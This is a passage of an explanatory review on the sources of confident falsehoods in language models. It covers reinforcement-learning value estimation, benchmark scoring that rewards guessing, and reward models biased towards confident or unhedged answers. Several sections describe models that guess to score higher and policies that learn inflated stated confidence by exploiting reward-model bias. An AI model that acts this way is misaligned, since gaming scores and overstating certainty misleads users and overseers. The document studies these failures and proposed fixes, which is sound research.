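V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)].

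For the best possible policy, the equation takes the maximum over actions:

V*(s) = max over a of E[r + γV*(s′) | s, a].

These equations are easy to solve when there are few enough states to list in a table. One method starts with any values, puts them into the right-hand side, and repeats with the results. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 it falls below 1% of its starting size within 459 rounds. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the same for a softened equation, in which a smooth function replaces the maximum. At γ = 1 the discount no longer shrinks the error, but if the response has limited length, the equations can be solved exactly by working backwards from its end.

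Language has far too many states to store a value for each in a table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens. A network has to estimate the values instead, so changing its estimate for one partial response also changes its estimates for others.

The network also lacks fixed labels to learn from. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, explain that how desirable a state is depends on how well the system is controlled afterwards, which nobody knows at the outset. Bootstrapping gets around this by using the network's own estimate for the next state as part of the label. With parameters w and step size α, the simplest update is

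change in w = α · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] · ∇V(s),

where ∇V(s) is the gradient of V(s) with respect to w. The update moves V(s) towards the target r + γV(s′). But V(s′) depends on w as well, and the update ignores this. Once w has changed, the target has changed too. This is why the method, called a semi-gradient method, is not gradient descent on a fixed objective. In ordinary regression, a small enough step reduces the error on the training data. Here nothing guarantees that any particular quantity falls from one update to the next.

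Differentiating the target as well would give true gradient descent on the squared temporal-difference error, but that is the wrong objective. Kang shows that squaring a sampled error adds a bias. On average, the squared error equals the squared mismatch in the Bellman equation plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. Minimising it would favour a critic that gives similar values to all the possible next states, which would reduce the differences that credit assignment needs.

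At λ = 1, the target is the actual final reward and contains no estimate, so training the critic is plain regression. Yuan and colleagues recommend this setting for its stability.

### A value estimate that runs away

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised a two-state example that shows how badly bootstrapping can go wrong. The first state, Start, always leads to the second, End, which leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The value function has one parameter, w, and gives Start the value w and End the value 2w, so both values are exactly right when w = 0.

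van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, analyse what happens if training updates only Start. The temporal-difference error is

0 + γ · 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w.

If γ is above one half, this has the same sign as w, so every update moves w further from zero. With γ = 0.99, a step size of 0.1 and a starting w of 1, Start has the value 1 and its target is 1.98, so the first update raises w to 1.098. That also raises the value of End to 2.196 and the target to about 2.17, so the target rises nearly twice as much as the value of Start. Each update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates w is about 11,500 times its original size.

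Updating End reduces w, but only slightly, because End's target is almost as high as its value. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 25 updates of End to outweigh one update of Start. An agent that learned from its own experience would make that many, because it spends most of its time in End. The problem comes from updating the states in different proportions from those in which the policy visits them.

Updating both states equally often isn't enough to prevent divergence. In the original version, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy refitted w to both targets at once by least squares, and found that each round multiplies w by 6γ/5, so the estimate diverges whenever γ is above 5/6. At 0.99, it grows about 30-million-fold in 100 rounds. Each fit is the best possible, the rewards are correct, and the function can represent the right answer. The example also has no choice of actions, so a bad policy can't be responsible.

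Small changes to the set-up can remove the problem. If the target for Start were the actual return, which is zero, each update at the same step size would shrink w by 10%. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that adding one more learnable parameter makes the original version converge, although the estimates first grow very large.

### The deadly triad

The example combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which here means updating states in proportions that don't match how often the policy visits them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call this combination the "deadly triad" because value estimates can grow without limit when all three are present. Researchers use function approximation to handle huge numbers of states, bootstrapping to reduce noise, and off-policy learning to make use of old data.

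Divergence does not always happen, and Van Hasselt and colleagues ran Atari experiments to find out how often it occurs with deep networks. A common precaution is a target network, a slower-changing copy of the value network that supplies the targets, but it only slows the divergence in the two-state example. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, prove that adding a penalty on large parameters restores convergence for several algorithms with linear value functions.

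But an estimate that converges may still be wrong. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson cite a 2011 counterexample by Kolter in which the solution can be arbitrarily far from the true values if the data come from a very different policy from the one being evaluated and the function can't represent those values exactly. This may be the more relevant danger for language models, because developers would notice a critic whose predictions reached the thousands but might not notice one that was consistently wrong by 0.1.

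PPO training of a language model has only part of the triad. The critic is a network, and it bootstraps whenever its λ is below 1. But the data are nearly on-policy, because PPO generates fresh responses with a recent version of the policy and uses them for only a few updates. RLOO and GRPO have no critic, so the triad can't affect them. The divergence examples therefore give little reason to expect runaway values in today's language model training, but they do show that a correct reward and a sufficiently flexible network don't guarantee accurate values.

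### Overestimation from taking a maximum

Value estimates can also be systematically too high. Q-learning, a widely used off-policy method, estimates Q for each action and bootstraps from the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose there are ten actions, all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest is 1.54 on average, and about 2.5 if there are 100 actions.

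This is also the winner's curse, but the errors are in the value estimates, and the reward may be perfect. Bootstrapping then passes the overestimate back to earlier states, where taking the maximum again adds to it. If new errors of the same size arose at every step, the bias at γ = 0.99 would grow to about 150, even though every true value is zero.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the average in the ten-action example returns to zero.

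PPO's critic estimates the value of the current policy rather than taking a maximum, and each update moves the policy only slightly towards the tokens with the highest estimated advantages. But repeated updates still favour tokens whose advantages are overestimated. The policy then produces those tokens more often, which limits the damage because their actual rewards enter the data. How well this works depends on the weight training gives to those rewards, which at λ = 0.95 is very small for tokens far from the end.

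### From wrong values to bad policies

Policy iteration, a standard method of dynamic programming, estimates the values of actions under the current policy and then switches to the actions with the highest estimates. Actor-critic methods such as PPO do something similar in small steps. Policy iteration reaches the best policy if the values are exact, but it may never settle on a policy if they are approximate.

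Bertsekas (2010), in *Approximate Policy Iteration*, shows this with another pair of states, again valued at w and 2w. Put in terms of rewards, an agent in the first state can almost always stay and earn 1 each time, or it can move to the second state and back, earning nothing. Staying is the best policy, and with a discount of 0.9 it gives the first state an estimate of about 10, which is correct. But the second state's estimate must then be about 20, when its true value is about 9. Moving now looks better (0.9 × 20 = 18, against 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for staying), so the agent moves and earns nothing. Both estimates then fall to zero, which makes staying look best again, and the algorithm keeps switching forever between the best policy and one that earns nothing.

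Bertsekas writes that researchers showed "little apparent concern" about such oscillations, even though the oscillations may explain the poor results of approximate policy iteration on Tetris. He also warns that it is "by no means self-evident" that more accurate values lead to a better policy. Fairbank and Alonso's *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* adds examples in which the values themselves diverge while the policy always takes the action that looks best.

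There is a classical limit on how bad the policy can get, which Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis published in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. *Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (2024) states a standard variant. If every estimate of Q is within ε of the truth in every round, then

‖V* − V_(t+1)‖ ≤ γ^t · ‖V* − V_1‖ + 2ε / (1 − γ)².

V_t is the true value function of the policy in round t, V* is that of the best policy, and the double bars stand for the largest difference over all states. The first term on the right shrinks toward zero as the rounds go by, but the second doesn't, and at γ = 0.99 it is 20,000 times ε. An error of 0.01 in the estimates therefore gives a limit of 200. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, so this limit doesn't rule out any policy.

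The bound assumes that the error limit holds for every state and action, including those the policy never visits. It also assumes that the discount is below 1, that each round evaluates a fixed policy, and that the new policy takes the action with the highest estimate in every state. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to preference training with PPO. Such training normally has no discount, and at γ = 1 the right-hand side is infinite. PPO also changes its policy gradually instead of switching to the action with the highest estimate.

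The bound also describes a worst case. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy have a similar bound that grows very large near γ = 1. They call this "a severe weakness", but add that real applications may rarely come close to the bound. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) gives a version that uses a running total of errors in which older errors gradually count for less, so one bad early round does little lasting harm.

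*Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) connects the bound to λ. If the policy eventually settles, the factor that multiplies the error is

γ(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99 this is 9,900 for λ = 0, 589 for λ = 0.95 and 99 for λ = 1. Value errors can therefore do less harm when the algorithm bootstraps less. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues, who advise training the critic with λ = 1, though the bound leaves out the extra noise that a higher λ brings.

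### From faulty learning to confident errors

This theory shows that an algorithm can credit the wrong actions, misestimate values and settle on a poor policy even when the reward is correct. None of it covers confidence, so extending it to fluent, confident falsehoods is an inference that holds only under further conditions.

The learning algorithm can be at fault only if the reward scores the confident error below an honest alternative. Otherwise, even a perfect algorithm would learn the error, and the fault lies with the reward.

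To explain confident errors, the algorithm's mistakes in assigning credit must also be biased towards confidence, and random noise is not. Suppose a model settles on an answer and then chooses between assured and hesitant wording, and the reward depends only on the answer. Uniform credit will sometimes reward the assured wording and sometimes punish it, but these effects cancel out on average. Noise would produce an assured tone only if something else biased it in that direction.

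A critic could provide the bias. Suppose hesitant openings have mostly led to low scores in the past because the model hesitated on hard questions. The critic learns to lower its prediction from 0.3 to 0.2 after such an opening, although hesitating makes no difference to the score on this question. If the prediction stays low for the rest of a 200-token answer, the hesitant opening gets an advantage of about −0.1. At λ = 0.95, the actual reward has a weight of only about 0.004% at that distance, too little to correct the mistake. Training would then remove the hesitation and keep the wrong answer. This could happen even if the reward had no fault, but only if the critic made this particular error.

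Noise could more plausibly explain confidence in the sense of high model probability. Suppose a model gives each of two wrong dates a probability of 50%, in a long response whose score depends on other things. A random update is equally likely to make the split 60–40 or 40–60. Neither date gains on average, but the model becomes more confident in one of them either way. Many such updates could leave it nearly certain of one date by chance. The KL penalty and averaging over large batches both counteract this drift. Experiments are needed to determine whether the effect matters in practice.

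The mistakes must then persist through further training. As the policy generates new responses, their rewards provide more evidence against its errors, and a critic trained on actual rewards should eventually learn to estimate the value of hesitant openings accurately. The bias would have to shape the policy before the critic's estimates became accurate, or come from something the critic can't represent.

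Finally, this explanation requires a fault that leaves the writing intact. Diverging values or oscillating policies seem more likely to produce repetitive text, very short answers or a collapse in performance than a well-written response with one false date. Small, steady errors in estimated value are more consistent with such a response than the dramatic failures in textbook examples.

The most direct test would hold the reward, prompts and KL penalty fixed and change only how the algorithm assigns credit, for instance by replacing the critic's predictions with averages over many sampled continuations. If credit assignment is the cause, confident errors should become rarer at the same level of reward. If they don't, a better critic may speed up training without making the model's expressed confidence more accurate.

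## The view that models are taught to guess

Confident errors may come less from preference training than from pretraining and the way developers evaluate models. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if all the training text were true. Later training should remove them, but most tests give no credit for admitting doubt, so developers end up favouring models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) restates the argument and adds experiments.

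### From judging text to writing it

Pretraining shows a model text without marking any of it true or false. To find out which errors to expect, Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid text with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text comes only from V. In the judging task, half the examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random from E. Any language model can do this task. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem then states that

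error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of misjudgement. In the first, the model accepts a false text. That text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task but more than 1/|E| of what the model writes, so its share of the writing is at least twice its share of the judging task.

Suppose instead that the model rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the training distribution, and so 5% of the judging task. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of what it writes also falls below the threshold. Nearly all of that 10% must be false, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

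The term δ measures how far the model is from calibrated in this sense. It is the gap between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining should make δ small because, if there were a gap, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a constant and rescaling would reduce the pretraining loss further.

The bound can be nearly exact, as it is for a birthday that never appears in the training text. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and its error rate in judging is 50%. With δ equal to zero, the theorem gives an error rate in writing of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

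### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. If 20 out of 100 statements about birthdays concern people who are mentioned only once, the chance that the next statement concerns somebody new is about 20%. Facts that appear only once indicate how many others the text has left out. They need not cause errors themselves, since a model can memorise them.

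For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, the bound becomes

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

with a probability of at least 99%. Here s is the share of singletons among N training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is the limit for very large N. With δ at zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and 100 million guarantee 18%.

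Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen. For other questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random. So it copies how often people decline to answer a question, and that rate doesn't depend on whether the algorithm has learned the answer.

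The theorem also explains why pretrained models rarely misspell words or get national capitals wrong. Spelling follows patterns, and capitals appear many times in the training data. But models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though these usually appear several times too. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They give the same explanation for DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered either two or three. The model reads tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts correctly.

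### What the theorem does not cover

The result applies to pretrained models under the strong assumptions that the training text contains no errors, that questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing these assumptions should make errors more common. But the singleton bound also assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another, whereas many real facts can be partly predicted from others.

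An earlier version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had no prompts and no option to abstain. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it also had no notion of truth beyond the source documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it produced a statement not found there, even a true one. The later version avoids this by not specifying which statements count as errors.

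The bound doesn't make confident errors inevitable in chat assistants. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to the rest. It would never be wrong, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because its output would look nothing like the training text. Once later training has moved a model away from that text, δ may be so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

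The theorem also doesn't explain every kind of confidence. A calibrated model that hasn't learned a person's birthday spreads its probability over many dates. It may still state one of them without hedging, because people seldom hedge when they write down birthdays. DeepSeek-V3's three answers for Kalai's birthday fit this pattern. A model that regularly gives a single wrong date a probability of 90% is no longer calibrated, and the cause is more likely to be something after pretraining.

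### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average, however small p is. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

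Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When prompted to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. It gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions than before, but only about six more were right.

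### Stating the penalty

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and tell the model so in the question. Abstaining still scores zero. Answering with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

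| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

One objection to the paper is that penalising wrong answers is an old idea. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970, and the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but say that adding a few specialised tests is not enough while the main benchmarks still reward lucky guesses. They want the benchmarks that developers already use to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in each question. Otherwise, whether a model that often abstains scores higher than one that usually answers can depend on a threshold that neither was given.

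To test the incentive, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple method for reducing errors to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Grok 4's falling from 49% to 36%, so a developer looking at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the method raised all four scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

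Stating the penalty also helped without the consistency check. With a one-point penalty, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question mentioned the penalty. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. The models also seem to overestimate their chances of being right, and a new scoring rule in the prompt doesn't correct that. If they guessed only because a rule had rewarded guessing, stating the opposite rule should have stopped them.

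Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining also leave out much of what people do when unsure, such as hedging, omitting a doubtful detail or asking a question.

### Preference raters and exam graders

On this view, a pretrained model may be well calibrated and later training may make its calibration worse. The pretraining loss favours probabilities that match the data, and maximising a reward does not. Suppose a model gives three dates probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and these match how often each answer is right over many similar questions. If only right answers are rewarded, the best policy always gives the first date. The model's probability for that date rises from 40% to 100%, but the date is still right only 40% of the time. A KL penalty would limit the shift but not reverse it.

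Losing calibration can sometimes help, though. A model that learns to say "I don't know" where the training text would have named a date moves away from the pretraining distribution and makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and DPO with reducing some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

The more serious objection is that people who compare responses need not treat "I don't know" as equal to a wrong answer. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A reward model trained on judgements that followed this order would discourage wild guesses. The argument from zero-one scoring applies directly only where that score is the training reward, as it often is with verifiable rewards.

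Kalai and colleagues connect benchmarks to preference-trained models indirectly. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so they may choose a version that guesses even if the raters disliked guessing. This is plausible, but the experiments compare finished models and prompts, so they don't show that a developer's choice of benchmark made a particular model guess more.

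Raters can also reward guessing unintentionally by missing errors. Suppose a grader deducts 3 points for each error they notice but gives a full point for each one they miss. If they notice a share q of errors, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right, p, is greater than 1 − 1/(4q). A grader who catches every error sets the threshold at 75%, as intended. One who catches half sets it at 50%, and one who catches a quarter makes any guess worthwhile. When graders miss errors, the view that models are taught to guess becomes hard to distinguish from the view that the reward is flawed, particularly if reward models also give higher scores to a confident tone.

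### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) made a similar argument when it launched AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It wrote that grading without a penalty for errors gives models and laboratories an incentive to attempt every question. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly.

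In late October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported this rate as 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, because the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. A model with 40% accuracy and a rate of 20% would give just as many wrong answers. The rate also doesn't measure how confident the wrong answers were.

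Guessing rates can change quickly from one model to the next. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate as 88%, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its successor's was 38 points lower. A model doesn't need to be large to abstain. The very small LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, the third lowest on the current test. Kalai and colleagues had argued that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits, since a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

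Some leaderboards have also begun to score wrong answers below abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of its overall index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate on the same test. If a model answers half the questions correctly and a quarter wrongly, and abstains on the rest, one more guess raises its index score only if the guess is more than about 67% likely to be right. But other parts of the index still give no credit for abstaining, including HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions with a weight of 10%.

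The spread from 4% to 59% shows that strong models can differ greatly in how much they guess, even though their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. It doesn't show which training choice causes the difference, because models from different companies differ in pretraining data, preference data and rewards at the same time. Some of the variation may not come from training, because Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% rather than 11% at medium reasoning effort.

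## Does preference training make models surer and wrong answers more convincing?

Researchers can isolate the effect of preference training by giving a reward model answers that differ only in how sure they sound, or by comparing one model before and after training. Comparing models from different companies can't isolate it. If the reward is responsible for confident errors, reward models should score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant one, and policies trained on those scores should learn to sound more confident.

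### Random confidence scores

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better ("chosen") response to each prompt with a worse ("rejected") one. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each response, so the scores were unrelated to the quality of the responses.

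They made four comparisons. When the responses had no confidence scores attached, the reward models usually preferred the chosen response. When the chosen response had a low confidence score and the rejected one had a high score, the reward models preferred the rejected response far more often. In the other two comparisons, the responses were identical except for their confidence scores. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, both for chosen responses and for rejected ones.

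A reward model can reasonably score a good response higher when it expresses high confidence, but doing the same for a bad response is an error that could teach a policy to be overconfident. Leng and colleagues found this error in ArmoRM, a reward model of the kind used with PPO, and in Tülu 2 DPO, a DPO-trained model whose log-ratios serve as a reward.

The test is somewhat artificial. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models had little training on the format they were scoring. In addition, a rejected response in RewardBench may be accurate but worse for some other reason.

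### What policies learn from the bias

Leng and colleagues tested whether policies pick up the bias by asking publicly available models to rate their confidence on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. They compared a version of Llama3-8B before and after PPO, and Tülu 2 7B before and after DPO. The preference-trained versions gave mostly high scores, a narrower range than the earlier versions used.

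They then trained their own models, starting from supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. One run used plain PPO with an ordinary reward model. A second used the same kind of reward model, but a quarter of its single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. Two more runs, PPO-M and PPO-C, used such prompts with a corrected reward.

The table compares the runs for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA without step-by-step reasoning. It includes an upper limit on the model's average confidence, equal to its accuracy plus its calibration error. This limit holds because the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the average absolute gap. The table also includes the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means stated confidence doesn't help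 tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Upper limit on average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 20.8 | 92.6% | 0.59 |
| Plain PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 93.7% | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 22.2 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 89.1% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 81.6% | 0.58 |

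Plain PPO had a modest effect. In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B, calibration error was lower after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone in nine of twelve cases (six datasets, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning). They nevertheless write that PPO made calibration worse. A model can state higher confidence and still be better calibrated if its accuracy rises by more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO raised accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 54.8% to 73.9%, and the calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points.

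The effect was much larger when the training prompts asked for confidence. After training on those prompts, Llama3-8B had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six datasets when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. This fits a model that claims nearly full confidence on every question, whether its answer is right or wrong. The PPO-M run used the same prompts and algorithm and differed only in its reward model, so its lower calibration error is good evidence that an error in the reward can make a model's stated confidence too high.

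### Two corrections to the reward

PPO-M corrects the reward model before the policy is optimised. Leng and colleagues took existing preference pairs, made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each response, and fine-tuned the reward model with the loss

−log σ(r(good, high) − r(good, low)) − log σ(r(bad, low) − r(bad, high)).

The two terms need no new labels. The first trains the reward model to score the chosen response higher when its confidence is high, and the second trains it to score the rejected response higher when its confidence is low.

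PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement from the response, scores what remains, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores. If r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, m is the running average and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5).

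Suppose the running average score is 1. A response that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 10%. A response that scores −1 gets −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward for responses that score above the average and lowers it for those that score below it.

Leng and colleagues highlight PPO-M's result on GSM8K, where Llama3-8B's calibration error fell by 6.44 points and its accuracy rose by 2.73 points. Accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 74.3% for the run with confidence prompts and an ordinary reward model and 73.9% for plain PPO. Both corrections also roughly preserved PPO's gains on two tests of general conversation and problem solving.

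Neither correction teaches a model to state accurate probabilities. The PPO-C adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so a policy does best by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. An intermediate value such as 70% is never the best choice. PPO-M compares only high scores with low ones, so it gives the model no reason to choose 7 over 9. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut the calibration error to 4.6 points, but its AUC was no higher than that of plain PPO, which means the model had become less confident overall without getting better at recognising its wrong answers.

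Both methods also use the reward model's score as a proxy for whether a response is correct. If the reward model scores a false answer too highly because it sounds confident, they will encourage high stated confidence in that answer.

Some of the overconfidence existed before preference training. Without step-by-step reasoning, the supervised fine-tuned version of Llama3-8B got only 12.2% of GSM8K problems right and had a calibration error of 86.1 points, so it must have stated high confidence in most of its wrong answers. The error was still 83.9 points with PPO-M and 80.3 with PPO-C.

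### A study that found little change

By contrast, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction tuning damaged calibration, but three epochs of PPO did no significant further harm. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, then trained it with PPO.

Leng and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a number, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigned to its answer. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the model predicted the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The two results don't contradict each other, because a model can learn to write "Confidence: 10" while still assigning the same probabilities as before.

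The training may also have changed the model too little to reveal an effect. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones, and they had found that LoRA limited the damage from instruction tuning. They trained their reward model on responses ranked by GPT-4, not people. OpenAI's histograms for GPT-4 showed worse calibration of token probabilities after reinforcement learning, so the finding for LLaMA-7B doesn't hold for every model.

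*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on how models express doubt, cites a 2023 finding that RLHF made token probabilities less well calibrated but numerical statements of confidence better calibrated. Stated confidence may therefore depend heavily on the model and on how researchers ask for it.

### Newer reward models and hedged answers

People usually express doubt in words, not as a score out of ten. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on answers that began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

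The MMLU results, from multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, show how far the reward models were from that order. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy across all four question sets when only the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Preferred a plain wrong answer to the same answer hedged | Preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged right one | Average fall in accuracy (points) |
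|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 62.4% | 54.0% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 97.1% | 69.1% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 93.9% | 44.4% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 71.7% | 43.2% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.6% | 53.7% | 27.1 |

The average drop was 22.6 points. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it, so the bias wasn't confined to weak or outdated reward models. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, penalised hedging the least.

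On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B always scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged one, even where it had failed to score that answer above the wrong one. This is more worrying than a penalty for hedging that applies mainly to questions the reward model can answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B was more discriminating on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers. It scored the plain version of the right answer higher 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 23.5% of the time when it hadn't. On the same set it also scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain one, so the bias against hedging is not universal.

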